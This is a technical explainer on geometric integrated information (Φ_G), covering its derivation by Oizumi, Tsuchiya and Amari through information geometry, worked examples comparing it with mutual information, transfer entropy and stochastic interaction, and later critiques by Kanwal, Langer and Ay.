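# Geometric integrated information (Φ_G): the framework of Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari

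## What problem was the framework meant to solve?

Geometric integrated information (Φ_G) measures how strongly the parts of a system influence one another as the system moves from one moment to the next. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2016) proposed it in *Unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, along with a general method for measuring such influences. The method measures the strength of chosen influences by how much the real system's statistics differ from those of the closest model without those influences. Although the measure grew out of research on consciousness, its mathematics does not refer to consciousness or brains, and Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari offered it for analyzing complex systems in general.

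Masafumi Oizumi, a theoretical neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan, had worked with Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin on integrated information theory (IIT), the theory of consciousness from which the measure takes its name. Shun-ichi Amari, also at RIKEN, contributed the geometry. The survey *An Elementary Introduction to Information Geometry* credits him with founding the modern form of that field, which treats a family of probability distributions as a space with points, surfaces and shortest paths. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, at Monash University in Melbourne, studies consciousness experimentally. Alvarez (2016), in *The geometry of consciousness is a multi-dimensional math trip*, describes a study in which Tsuchiya, Oizumi and others used recordings from inside the brains of neurosurgical patients as they looked at faces that were sometimes hidden from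 awareness.

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari set out the main derivations in a preprint, *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, dated 16 October 2015. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version online on 6 December 2016 and in its print issue of 20 December.

### Consciousness as a quantity

Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. The theory reverses the usual order by starting from experience and reasoning to the brain. *Integrated information theory* (Tononi, 2015) describes how the theorist identifies the essential properties of consciousness, infers what a physical system must be like to account for them, and can then in principle work out for any system whether it is conscious, how much, and what it is experiencing. One of those properties is unity. A person sees the left and right halves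 of the visual field in a single experience, so the underlying physical system must also be more than a collection of separate parts. IIT measures how much more with integrated information, Φ, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently.

Oizumi's illustration, which Alvarez reports, is a digital camera. The sensor handles a great deal of information but does not integrate it, because its photodiodes do not interact. Each would work as before if separated from the others.

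Integrated information theory (IIT) predicts that Φ is high in full wakefulness and low in dreamless sleep or deep anaesthesia. To test this directly, researchers have to calculate Φ, or something close to it, from recorded brain activity. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016) points out that the evidence usually cited for IIT is less direct. One measure inspired by the theory does separate waking from deep sleep, anaesthesia and the effects of brain injury, but it measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, not integrated information itself. A working measure of Φ would also be useful clinically, since some patients who appear unresponsive may be aware.

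In 2023 a number of scholars called integrated information theory (IIT) unfalsifiable pseudoscience, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth had earlier objected that it could ascribe consciousness to anything that integrates information. But even if IIT is wrong about consciousness, it is still possible to measure how much the parts of a system influence one another.

### Uncertainty, information and time

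All the measures in this field use four quantities from information theory. With logarithms to base 2, as here, the unit is the bit.

Entropy is the uncertainty about the value of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

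H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x)

If a switch keeps its previous position nine times in ten, an observer who knows that position still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the present one.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If the same switch is on half the time, its past gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about its present. This quantity is symmetric, so the present gives the same amount of information about the past.

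The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how badly one distribution, q, approximates another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If the two are swapped, it is 0.53 bits. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

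To apply these quantities to a system that changes over time, Oizumi and colleagues write the past states of its N elements as X = (x₁, …, x_N) and their present states, at a later time step, as Y = (y₁, …, y_N). The joint distribution p(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of past and present states, is the full model of the system.

This distribution contains two kinds of dependence. Equal-time interactions hold between elements at the same moment and can be detected from p(X) or p(Y) alone. Time-lagged interactions hold between the past and the present and appear in p(Y|X), the probabilities of each present state given each past state. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari call time-lagged interactions "causal", but caution that they mean causality inferred statistically from limited observation, which may differ from physical causation. For example, when two neurons fire together,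 one may have driven the other a moment earlier, or something outside the recording may have driven both.

### Why the original Φ was out of reach

The practical measures all take their bearings from the Φ of IIT 2.0, a version of the theory from 2008. Later versions are harder still to calculate. Averaged over present states, and for a system divided into parts, this Φ comes to

Φ = I(X;Y) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ)

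where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the past and present states of part i. It is the information that the whole carries across time, minus what the parts carry separately. The formula comes with a condition. It treats every past state as equally likely, whatever the system actually does, because the theory wants to represent the full repertoire of states open to the system. This uniform distribution is the one with maximum entropy.

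The condition makes the measure difficult to use. Brain recordings are often continuous voltages, and continuous variables have no unique maximum entropy distribution. Even when each element is either on or off, the calculation requires the probability of every present state after every possible past state. Twenty such elements have 1,048,576 joint states. Ten minutes of recording at a thousand samples a second gives 600,000 observations, so more than 40% of those states must be missing from the recording.

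Barrett and Seth (2011) also point out, in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, that the original Φ applies only to Markovian systems, whose next state depends only on the current state. Complex biological systems typically depend on earlier states too, and it is unclear how one would impose a uniform past on them.

IIT also requires finding the division of the system across which the least information is integrated, which means trying every possible division. Twenty elements can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways. Replacing the uniform distribution over past states does not remove this problem.

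### The practical measures

Barrett and Seth replaced the uniform distribution over past states with the distribution observed in the data. The formula then works for continuous signals and for systems with memory, and it needs only variances and covariances when the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The results in simulated networks of eight elements were mostly as hoped. A ring of one-way connections scored about twice as high as an open chain, and a ring of two-way connections scored about twice as high as the one-way ring. The drawback was a change of meaning. The original Φ partly measures capacity, or what a system could do, whereas the new one describes a process, or what the system did during the recording.

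Barrett and Seth also considered an existing alternative, stochastic interaction, from Ay's *Information geometry on complexity and stochastic interaction* (2001). The standard way of quantifying dependence compares the joint distribution of several units with the distribution they would have if they were independent. Ay objected that this comparison covers only a single moment, and extended it to systems that evolve step by step. Stochastic interaction is the extra uncertainty about the present that comes from predicting each part from its own past alone instead of predicting the whole system from its whole past. Ay's paper, which was about complexity and not consciousness, was not published in a journal until 2015. In Barrett and Seth's examples, stochastic interaction behaved much like their own measure, but they kept theirs as the main one because it follows the idea of "whole minus parts"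 more literally.

Causal density came from a different tradition, based on Granger causality, which economists and neuroscientists had long used. Granger causality tests whether the past of one element improves the prediction of another beyond what the remaining elements' pasts already allow. Transfer entropy expresses the same idea in terms of information, and the two are equivalent for Gaussian variables. Causal density is the sum of these pairwise influences, used as a measure of how integrated the system is.

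In January 2016, between the preprint and the final version of the Φ_G paper, Oizumi, Amari and Tsuchiya published another measure, Φ* ("phi star"), with Toru Yanagawa and Naotaka Fujii. Φ* treats the present state as a coded message about the past. A decoder using the true probabilities can extract the full mutual information, I, while one using a mismatched model, in which the parts evolve independently, extracts a smaller amount, I*. The loss, Φ* = I − I*, is the integrated information. Oizumi and colleagues wanted a measure that would work on real recordings and keep the meaning of the original Φ. They showed that Φ* equals the original Φ when the past states are given a uniform distribution, as they were in the original. For Gaussian data, they also gave a formula that avoids summing over all possible states.

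By then the field had many candidate measures. Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) sorted the possible measures by three choices, with five, twelve and seven options, giving 420 combinations. Only a handful met his minimum list of attractive properties. Researchers needed a reason to prefer one measure to another and an account of how the measures were related.

### Overcounting and contamination

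Oizumi and colleagues gave their reason in the form of two mathematical difficulties that arise when one tries to measure many influences at once.

One problem is that measuring influences separately and adding the results overestimates their total when they overlap, because the shared portion is counted more than once. The 2015 preprint gives an example with two binary elements. Their past states are x₁ and x₂, with all four combinations equally likely. Both present states equal the exclusive-or (XOR) of the past ones, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match.

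| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows only x₂ has an even chance of guessing y₂, but one who also knows x₁ can predict y₂ with certainty. The transfer entropy from x₁ to y₂ is therefore 1 bit. By the same reasoning, the influence of x₂ on y₁ is also 1 bit, so the two influences add up to 2 bits. But the present state as a whole is either 00 or 11, each half the time, so the past can remove only 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The sum is twice the total information that passes from past to present because, as the table shows, y₁ and y₂ are the same bit, and the sum counts it twice. Causal density is a sum of this kind and has the same fault.

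The other difficulty is that stochastic interaction also counts correlations that don't come from the parts influencing each other. Suppose that at every step a new flip of a hidden fair coin sets two elements to the same value. Their past states don't help predict their present ones, so the mutual information between past and present is zero. But stochastic interaction is 1 bit, because it is the difference between the uncertainty when the elements are predicted separately (1 bit each, so 2 bits in total) and the uncertainty when they are predicted together (1 bit, since they always agree).

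Oizumi and colleagues had shown the same thing with two simulated units that had no connections, even to themselves, but received correlated random noise. As they raised the correlation from 0 to 1, stochastic interaction rose steadily, reaching about 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9, while the information from past to present stayed at zero. Barrett and Seth had not encountered this problem because the noise in their simulations was independent across elements. Real recordings are unlikely to meet that condition, since any unrecorded common input will correlate the signals.

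The effect appears in simulations and also in recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of an awake monkey. When Oizumi and colleagues lengthened the gap between "past" and "present" in these recordings from 1 to 500 milliseconds, the past carried less and less information about the present, as expected, but stochastic interaction remained large. Φ* peaked at a gap of about 20 milliseconds and never exceeded the mutual information.

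Φ* already handled correlated noise and did not depend on adding up pairwise influences. Oizumi and colleagues were less sure how it related to transfer entropy and Granger causality, or whether any sum of local influences could serve as a global measure, and they expected information geometry to help. That work led to Φ_G, the smallest KL divergence from the full model to any model without influences between parts across time. This definition removes all those influences together and still allows elements to be correlated at the same moment.

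## How does one calculation yield four different measures?

Φ_G comes from a procedure that works for any choice of influences to cut. The analyst starts with the full model p(X,Y), chooses which influences to cut, and writes down a condition that every distribution without those influences must satisfy. A distribution q(X,Y) that meets the condition is a disconnected model, and there are usually infinitely many. The analyst then finds the disconnected model with the smallest KL divergence from the full model. That divergence is the measure, and Oizumi and colleagues interpret it as the information lost by making the cut.

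The four measures use the same calculation and differ only in the condition applied. Ay had already proposed comparing a system with the nearest "split" system, as Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017) note in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*. Oizumi and colleagues showed that this comparison yields several familiar measures, and then chose a new condition.

### Distributions as points in a space

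The switch from the earlier example keeps its previous position nine times in ten. Its past and present positions have four possible combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1. Any three of these probabilities determine the fourth, so each possible distribution over the combinations is a point in a three-dimensional solid. Geometers call a smooth space of this kind a manifold.

If the past and present positions were independent, the probability of "on" before and the probability of "on" after would be enough to specify the distribution. Because they need only these two numbers, the independent distributions form a surface inside the solid. The real switch's distribution lies off that surface. Projecting it means finding the point on the surface with the smallest divergence from it, which here is the distribution of two independent fair coins. The divergence is 0.53 bits, the same as the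 mutual information between the switch's past and present. Two switches observed at two moments need 15 dimensions instead of three, but the procedure is the same.

The framework uses the divergence D(p‖q), with the real system as p, so the divergence is averaged over what the system does. A disconnected model that gives zero probability to something the system does has infinite divergence, so it cannot be the closest.

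Researchers have since used the same tools for other purposes. Ito, Oizumi and Amari (2018), in *Unified framework for the entropy production and the stochastic interaction*, connected one of the measures to thermodynamics. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, used projections to isolate synergy, the information that several sources provide only in combination.

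### Four conditions, four measures

The most drastic cut removes every influence of the past on the present:

q(X,Y) = q(X) q(Y)

For any q of this form, the divergence separates into three terms:

D(p‖q) = I(X;Y) + D(p(X)‖q(X)) + D(p(Y)‖q(Y))

The last two terms cannot be negative, and both are zero when q matches the real system's distribution of past states and its distribution of present states. The loss from cutting everything is therefore the remaining term, the mutual information I(X;Y).

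A much smaller cut removes the influence of one element, xᵢ, on one present state, yⱼ. If X₋ᵢ stands for the past states of all the other elements, the condition is

q(yⱼ|X) = q(yⱼ|X₋ᵢ)

One can write any joint distribution as a product of three factors: the distribution of X, the distribution of yⱼ given X, and the distribution of the other present states given X and yⱼ. The condition restricts only the middle factor. The closest disconnected model copies the other two from the real system and uses p(yⱼ|X₋ᵢ) for the middle one. The loss is

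H(yⱼ|X₋ᵢ) − H(yⱼ|X)

which is the transfer entropy from xᵢ to yⱼ, given the other elements' pasts.

Stochastic interaction comes from requiring the parts to evolve separately:

q(Y|X) = q(Y₁|X₁) × q(Y₂|X₂) × … × q(Yₘ|Xₘ)

Again, each factor can be chosen separately, and the best choice is the actual p(Yᵢ|Xᵢ). The minimum is Σᵢ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) − H(Y|X). The product form removes the influences between parts across time, but it also makes the parts' present states independent of one another given the whole past. The present states can still be correlated in such a model, but only if the past states were.

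For Φ_G, Oizumi and colleagues dropped that additional restriction. They required only that

q(Yᵢ|X) = q(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) for every part i

so that each part's present depends on no past but its own. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, restate this as a Markov condition: given a part's own past, its present is independent of the other parts' pasts. How the present states depend on each other at the same moment remains open. In the earlier example of two elements that follow a hidden coin, the real system already meets the condition, because no past state helps to predict anything. Φ_G is therefore zero.

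The drawback is that Φ_G has no general formula. The conditions apply to the parts separately, but the search is over their joint distribution, which cannot be chosen factor by factor. For discrete data, the minimum usually has to be found numerically.

We can still work out Φ_G by reasoning in simple cases such as the exclusive-or system. For either value of x₁, the correct y₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that predicts y₁ from x₁ alone can't do better than chance. The closest disconnected model produces 00 or 11 with equal probability, regardless of the past. Φ_G is 1 bit, the same as the mutual information, so it avoids the double counting that comes from adding the transfer entropies.

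### Why Φ_G is never the largest

If condition A allows every model that condition B allows, the loss under A is at most the loss under B, because the best match under B is also available under A.

Any model that satisfies the condition for mutual information or stochastic interaction also satisfies the condition for Φ_G. If the present is independent of the whole past, or if the parts evolve separately, then no part's present depends on another part's past. Φ_G therefore cannot exceed either measure. Oizumi and colleagues regard the bounds 0 ≤ Φ_G ≤ I(X;Y) as a requirement for any measure of integration.

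Mutual information and stochastic interaction have no such relation, and either can be larger. Two switches that each keep their own position regardless of the other have positive mutual information and zero stochastic interaction. The two elements driven by a hidden coin have zero mutual information and 1 bit of stochastic interaction. Stochastic interaction can also be larger without a hidden input. In the exclusive-or system, it is 2 bits, while mutual information is 1 bit.

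Kanwal and colleagues found that either mutual information or stochastic interaction can be larger in simulated Boltzmann machines, which are networks of two-state units that update at random with probabilities set by their weighted inputs. In five-unit networks with only positive weights, mutual information was larger on average. They also found a case with both positive and negative weights in which stochastic interaction was larger.

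Kitazono and colleagues give an ordering that seems to contradict this, with Φ_G smallest, stochastic interaction in the middle and "mutual information" largest. But their mutual information measures the dependence between one part's history (its past and present states together) and another's, rather than the dependence between the whole system's past and present.

### The Gaussian case

For continuous signals with Gaussian distributions, Φ_G is much easier to calculate. The full model is a linear rule,

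Y = AX + E

where the entry Aᵢⱼ of the connectivity matrix A gives the influence of xⱼ on yᵢ, and E is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at every step, with covariance matrix Σ(E). A disconnected model has the same form, Y = A′X + E′, and the conditions become statements about its matrices. For mutual information, A′ is zero. For transfer entropy from x₁ to y₂, only the entry A′₂₁ has to be zero. For Φ_G, with each element as its own part, every entry off the diagonal of A′ is zero. Stochastic interaction adds the condition that the noise covariance Σ(E′) is diagonal too.

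Whatever the disconnected model can no longer predict becomes part of its noise. For Φ_G,

Σ(E′) = Σ(E) + (A − A′) Σ(X) (A − A′)ᵀ

and the search is for the diagonal A′ that makes the determinant |Σ(E′)| as small as possible. Then

Φ_G = ½ log₂ ( |Σ(E′)| / |Σ(E)| )

Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017) print this ratio upside down in *Geometry of Information Integration*, which would make Φ_G negative whenever it should be positive. The ratio is correct in the preprint and in *phi_G_Gauss_AL.m*, the program Oizumi and Kitazono (2017) wrote to calculate Φ_G. The program also handles parts with several elements, for which A′ keeps a block of entries for each part and only the entries linking different parts are zero.

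The determinant of a noise covariance matrix, called the generalized variance, measures the joint prediction error of several variables. One multivariate form of Granger causality compares this error in a full and a restricted regression. Φ_G for Gaussian data makes the same comparison, using a restricted regression with all influences between parts removed.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two units, all four entries of A are 0.4, and the noise in each unit is independent with variance 1. Each unit then depends equally on its own past and on the other's. In the steady state, the system's covariance matrix satisfies Σ(X) = AΣ(X)Aᵀ + Σ(E). Solving this equation gives each unit a variance of 17/9, or about 1.89, and the pair a covariance of 8/9, so the determinant of Σ(X) is 25/9.

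In a steady state the present has the same covariance as the past, so the mutual information is ½ log₂(25/9), or 0.737 bits.

When each unit is predicted from both units' pasts, the error variance is 1. When it is predicted from its own past alone, the best prediction is 10/17 times its past value, and the error variance rises to 21/17, about 1.235. Each transfer entropy is therefore ½ log₂(21/17), or 0.152 bits. Stochastic interaction is log₂(21/17), or 0.305 bits. It equals the sum of the two transfer entropies here because the noise in the two units is independent.

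For Φ_G, the symmetry of the system suggests the same value, a, for both diagonal entries of A′. The determinant to minimize is

|Σ(E′)| = [1 + (25/9)(0.8 − a)²] × (1 + a²)

Its minimum is about 1.509, at a = 0.624, which gives Φ_G = 0.297 bits.

This is slightly less than stochastic interaction because the noise in the two units has a correlation of about −0.12 in the closest disconnected model, although the real noise has none. That correlation slightly reduces the mismatch between the model and the real system. The projection may change equal-time correlation if doing so brings the disconnected model closer to the real system. Φ_G is commonly described as leaving this correlation alone, which is true only in the sense that the condition does not restrict it.

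*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) splits stochastic interaction into the "whole minus parts" measure and the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. In this example, the first is 0.124 bits and the second is 0.181 bits, so more than half of the stochastic interaction is correlation between simultaneous states. Here, though, that correlation arises from the units' past influences, not from any outside source.

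### From one cut to all of them

A system of two units has four time-lagged influences: x₁ on y₁, x₁ on y₂, x₂ on y₁ and x₂ on y₂. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 models. Oizumi and colleagues arrange them in levels, with the full model at the bottom. Above it are four models with one influence cut, then six with two cut, four with three and one with all four. A line joins two models that differ by one influence. Moving up a line never reduces the loss, because each cut narrows the set of probability distributions the model allows.

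At the top the loss is the mutual information. The transfer entropies are among the single cuts, and Φ_G is one of the six double cuts, the one that removes both influences between the units. There is no fixed order within a level, as the example system shows:

| Influences cut | Information lost (bits) |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0.152 |
| Both influences of x₁ | 0.278 |
| x₁ on y₂ and x₂ on y₁ (Φ_G) | 0.297 |
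| Both influences on y₁ | 0.459 |
| All four | 0.737 |

Cutting several influences together can lose less or more than the sum of the separate losses. Amari and colleagues describe the effects as subadditive, meaning that the joint loss is smaller. This holds for Φ_G here, since 0.297 is less than twice 0.152, but cutting both influences on y₁ loses 0.459 bits, while the separate losses add up to only 0.305. The joint loss is larger in this case because the two past states are correlated, so when only one is cut off, the other partly makes up for it.

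### A rival disconnected model, and two uses of one name

Another way to remove the influences between parts is to draw the system as a network of statistical dependencies and delete the lines from each part's past to the other parts' presents. Amari and colleagues call the result the diagonally split model. Its distributions have the form

q(X,Y) = f(X) g(Y) h₁(x₁,y₁) h₂(x₂,y₂)

for two units, where f, g, h₁ and h₂ are any positive functions that produce a valid distribution.

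The diagonally split model is mathematically convenient because its conditions are linear in the parameters that describe the logarithm of the distribution. Information geometers call a set of models defined this way flat. Because the set is flat, the closest model in it has the same p(X), the same p(Y) and the same relation between each unit's past and present as the real system. Nested flat sets also obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem, so the losses from successive cuts add up exactly. Liardi and colleagues give the example of two sources and one target, where this theorem becomes the chain rule of mutual information. The set of disconnected models for Φ_G is curved, so these results do not apply to it.

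The diagonally split model is convenient, but it doesn't remove all the influence between the parts. Deleting the line between x₁ and y₂ makes them independent given both x₂ and y₁, whereas the condition for Φ_G makes them independent given x₂ alone. In the diagonally split model, x₁ can still help to predict y₂, because x₁ is related to y₁, and y₁ to y₂. In the worked example, the closest diagonally split model still has influences of about 0.147 between the units, compared with 0.4 in the real system, and its divergence is only 0.207 bits. Amari and colleagues prefer Φ_G because a comparison model that keeps over a third of the influence between parts is hard to defend when the purpose is to measure that influence.

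They also place the decoding measure Φ* in this geometry. Φ* is the divergence from the full model to the closest point on a curve inside the diagonally split set, so it cannot be smaller than the diagonally split measure. In the example it is about 0.212 bits. Amari and colleagues do not prove a fixed order between Φ_G and either of these two measures.

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Kanwal and colleagues use "geometric integrated information" and the symbol Φ_G for the diagonally split measure, following a definition in Amari's 2016 textbook, and they mention that Oizumi and colleagues used a related but different set of models. Langer and Ay do the same in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020) and call the measure of Oizumi and colleagues Φ_CIS, after the conditional independence statements that define it.

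| Measure | Amari and colleagues | Kanwal and colleagues | Langer and Ay | Example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interaction | Φ_FS (fully split) | IF (total information flow) | Φ_SI | 0.305 |
| Geometric integrated information, as defined in 2016 by Oizumi and colleagues | Φ_G (causally split) | not calculated | Φ_CIS | 0.297 |
| Diagonally split measure | Φ_DS | Φ_G | Φ_G | 0.207 |

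The curves labelled Φ_G in Kanwal and colleagues' Boltzmann machine simulations therefore show the diagonally split measure, whereas Kitazono and colleagues use the name for the 2016 measure.

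## What must a measure of integration satisfy, and are the requirements right?

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari set four requirements for a measure of integrated information. It should never be negative, and it should be zero when the parts do not influence one another. It should not exceed I(X;Y), the mutual information between the whole system's past and present states. The disconnected model should also satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once an influence is cut, its source and target must be independent given the rest of the past state.

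In the published version of their 2016 paper, Oizumi and colleagues also state three postulates, absent from the preprint, about the strength of influences. To measure an influence, one has to decide what to compare the system with, what counts as removing the influence, and how to measure the difference. The framework uses the closest disconnected model, the Markov condition and the KL divergence, respectively. Langer and Ay credit Oizumi and colleagues with adding the Markov condition and the upper bound to Ay's earlier approach.

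### The reasons for the requirements

Integrated information is meant to be what a system loses when its parts stop influencing one another, so it is unclear what a negative value would mean. Kanwal and colleagues raise this objection to the "whole minus parts" measure, which can be negative. Suppose two elements always match, are on half the time, and keep their state from one step to the next. The whole carries 1 bit across time, but so does each element, so the measure equals 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Φ_G cannot be negative because it is a KL divergence.

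Φ_G also meets the requirement that a measure be zero when the parts do not influence one another. Stochastic interaction fails this requirement when the parts share noise, as in the hidden-coin example, and the diagonally split measure fails it when each part also depends on its own past state. In that case x₁ and y₁ together give some information about the noise in y₁, and therefore about y₂, which the diagonally split model does not allow. Amari and colleagues at one point write that integrated information should be zero only when the past and the present are independent. Φ_G does not meet that condition, since it is zero for two switches that each keep their own position.

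The upper bound is the mutual information between past and present, which is the information lost by cutting every influence of the past on the present. The argument for this bound is that cutting only the influences between parts should not lose more.

The Markov condition is meant to remove only the effect of xᵢ on yⱼ, and Amari and colleagues call it the minimal requirement for doing so. They leave correlations among the present states in place because noise that reaches several elements at once can produce them without any influence from the past.

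More than one measure can meet these requirements. Mutual information meets all but one of them, failing only because it is not zero for isolated switches. Langer and Ay show that applying the Markov condition to every pair of different elements leads to the condition for Φ_G, so any model that obeys the Markov condition for every such pair belongs to Φ_G's set. Therefore, no measure of this kind can be lower than Φ_G.

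### Two test cases

In the exclusive-or (XOR) system, the ordering of models that Oizumi and colleagues describe implies that Φ_G is exactly 1 bit. Cutting both influences between the units produces at least as much divergence from the full model as cutting one. The divergence from cutting one is the transfer entropy, which is 1 bit in each direction, so Φ_G is at least 1 bit. It also cannot exceed the mutual information, which is 1 bit.

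The other test case is the pair of unconnected units that receive correlated Gaussian noise. Both the mutual information and Φ_G are zero for this pair. If each unit's noise has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the product of the variances is 1 and the determinant of the noise covariance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Stochastic interaction is therefore ½ log₂(1/0.19), or about 1.20 bits, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

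Outside noise accounts for all of the stochastic interaction in the Gaussian system, and few people would call that integration. But the XOR system has no noise, and its stochastic interaction is still twice the mutual information.

### Does the upper bound discard real integration?

Kanwal and colleagues doubt that the mutual information I(X;Y) should be an upper bound on integration. In the Boltzmann machines they simulated, nothing outside the network correlates the units, so any correlation between the present states must come from the past, and some of it comes from the units' influences on one another. A disconnected model with freely correlated present states can reproduce some of that correlation, and Φ_G then leaves it out as if it had come from outside. The model behind the mutual information also allows present states to correlate freely, so I(X;Y) does not capture all the influence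 within the system either.

The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. When Kanwal and colleagues reduced the randomness in one network with both positive and negative weights, stochastic interaction kept rising while the diagonally split measure fell to zero.

In the XOR system, the closest disconnected model for Φ_G in effect uses a hidden random bit to make the outputs agree. The real system has no such bit, and its outputs agree only because each receives both inputs. If an engineer cut the two cross-connections and fed each loose end its own random bit, the outputs would become independent fair random bits. They would match the real system's output pair a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in the Φ_G model, and the loss would be 2 bits instead of 1. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) starts from a similar picture, treating connections as channels that interventions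 can corrupt individually, and proposes its own postulates for causal strength.

The lower figure can be defended for the XOR system, where the past supplies only 1 bit about the present, but not for a system in which two units with independent fair past states swap them, so that y₁ = x₂ and y₂ = x₁. One bit passes in each direction, and the two bits do not overlap. The mutual information, the sum of the transfer entropies and stochastic interaction are all 2 bits, but Φ_G is only 1 bit. Its closest disconnected model lets each unit keep its own state and flips both units together whenever a hidden coin lands heads, which gives the right result half the time. The other bit is lost because the model allows any correlation between the present states, not because of the bound, which 2 bits would satisfy.

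### A partial defence of the bound

Langer and Ay accept that the mutual information between past and present does not measure all the influence inside a system, but they would keep it as an upper bound when an unknown outside influence may be acting on the system. They argue that a measure of influence across time should be zero if the past gives no information about the present, however strongly the present states are correlated with each other. The set of disconnected models must then include every distribution in which the past and the present are independent. The closest of these has a divergence from the real system equal to the mutual information, I(X;Y), so the measure cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

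By this argument, anyone who defines integration as the smallest divergence from a fixed set of distributions q(X,Y), and wants it to be zero for the shared-noise system, must also accept the bound.

The alternative is to use more information about the system. When the outside influence W is known, Langer and Ay include it as a variable and obtain what they call the ground truth:

Φ_T = Σᵢ I(Yᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ, W)

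Each term is the information that the other elements' pasts give about element i's present, given its own past and the outside influence. Without outside influence, Φ_T equals stochastic interaction, and for two units both equal the sum of the two transfer entropies, which Oizumi and colleagues reject as an overestimate. The disagreement about the bound is therefore also about overcounting. The XOR system has 1 bit of integration if integration means the amount of information that reaches the present from the past, but 2 bits is the better answer if it means how far the system's behaviour depends on the connections between its parts.

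When W is unknown, as it usually is, Langer and Ay propose causal information integration, Φ_CII. Their disconnected models let each element depend on its own past and on a hidden variable that acts on all the elements at once and is independent of the past. Φ_CII is the smallest divergence from the real system to any such model, with any hidden variable. It satisfies the Markov condition and the upper bound, and it lies between Φ_G and Φ_T. An algorithm finds it by alternating between two projections, but may reach only a local minimum, so Langer and Ay run it from many random starting points. They also acknowledge that when the system has no outside influence, the hidden variable can account for real integration, which Φ_CII then leaves out. In the XOR system, Φ_CII is 1 bit, the same as Φ_G.

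### Disconnected models that no cut can produce

A separate complaint about Φ_G motivated the hidden variable. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, a graph represents the causal relations among variables, and its shape determines which variables are independent given which others. Langer and Ay want every disconnected model to have such a graph, to show which influences remain. The conditions for Φ_G do not generally correspond to any chain graph, a type of graph that combines arrows with undirected lines, and Langer and Ay show that adding hidden variables does not solve this problem.

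Without a graph, it is hard to tell whether a distribution in Φ_G's set describes a system whose parts no longer influence one another. Langer and Ay give an example in which y₂ influences y₁ at the same moment, which cannot happen in a system that evolves step by step. They drew 500 random distributions of this type and searched for the closest hidden-variable model to each, using 50 random starting points. The average divergence was about 0.15, whether the hidden variable had 2 states or 300. They took this as strong evidence for their conjecture that Φ_G's set contains distributions no hidden variable can reproduce.

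However, a hidden variable can reproduce every distribution in this test. It only has to take the value that y₂ will have and pass it to both outputs. For binary elements, two hidden states are enough, so the divergence should be zero. The search probably stopped before reaching the true minimum.

The conjecture is nevertheless true, and an example from work on Bell's theorem proves it. Let the past states be independent fair bits, and let each output on its own be a fair coin regardless of the past. The outputs differ when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and agree otherwise. Neither output alone depends on the past, so the system meets the condition for Φ_G, and Φ_G is zero. Suppose that a hidden variable fixes how y₁ responds to x₁ and how y₂ responds to x₂. If the outputs agree in the three cases where they should, they must also agree in the fourth, where they should not. A hidden-variable model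 can therefore be right at most three-quarters of the time, and Φ_CII is log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

These statistics can arise when a hidden coin sets y₁, and y₂ copies the coin except when both past states are 1. x₁ influences y₂, but the coin masks this influence unless y₂ is examined together with y₁. The table compares this "masked" system with the other three.

| Measure (bits) | XOR | Shared noise | Swap | Masked |
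|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Sum of transfer entropies | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stochastic interaction | 2 | 1.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Φ_CII (unknown outside influence) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Φ_T (known outside influence) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Prediction and intervention

Oizumi and colleagues use "causal" in a statistical sense, for influences that improve prediction in data from an undisturbed system. Integrated information theory (IIT) instead follows Pearl in using interventions, which means setting an element to a chosen state, in an experiment or in a calculation from known mechanisms, and seeing what changes. *System Integrated Information*, a paper on the theory's mathematics, defines "physical" as what one can observe and manipulate. The uniform distribution over past states in IIT 2.0 also represents an intervention, in which the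 system is put into every possible state equally often.

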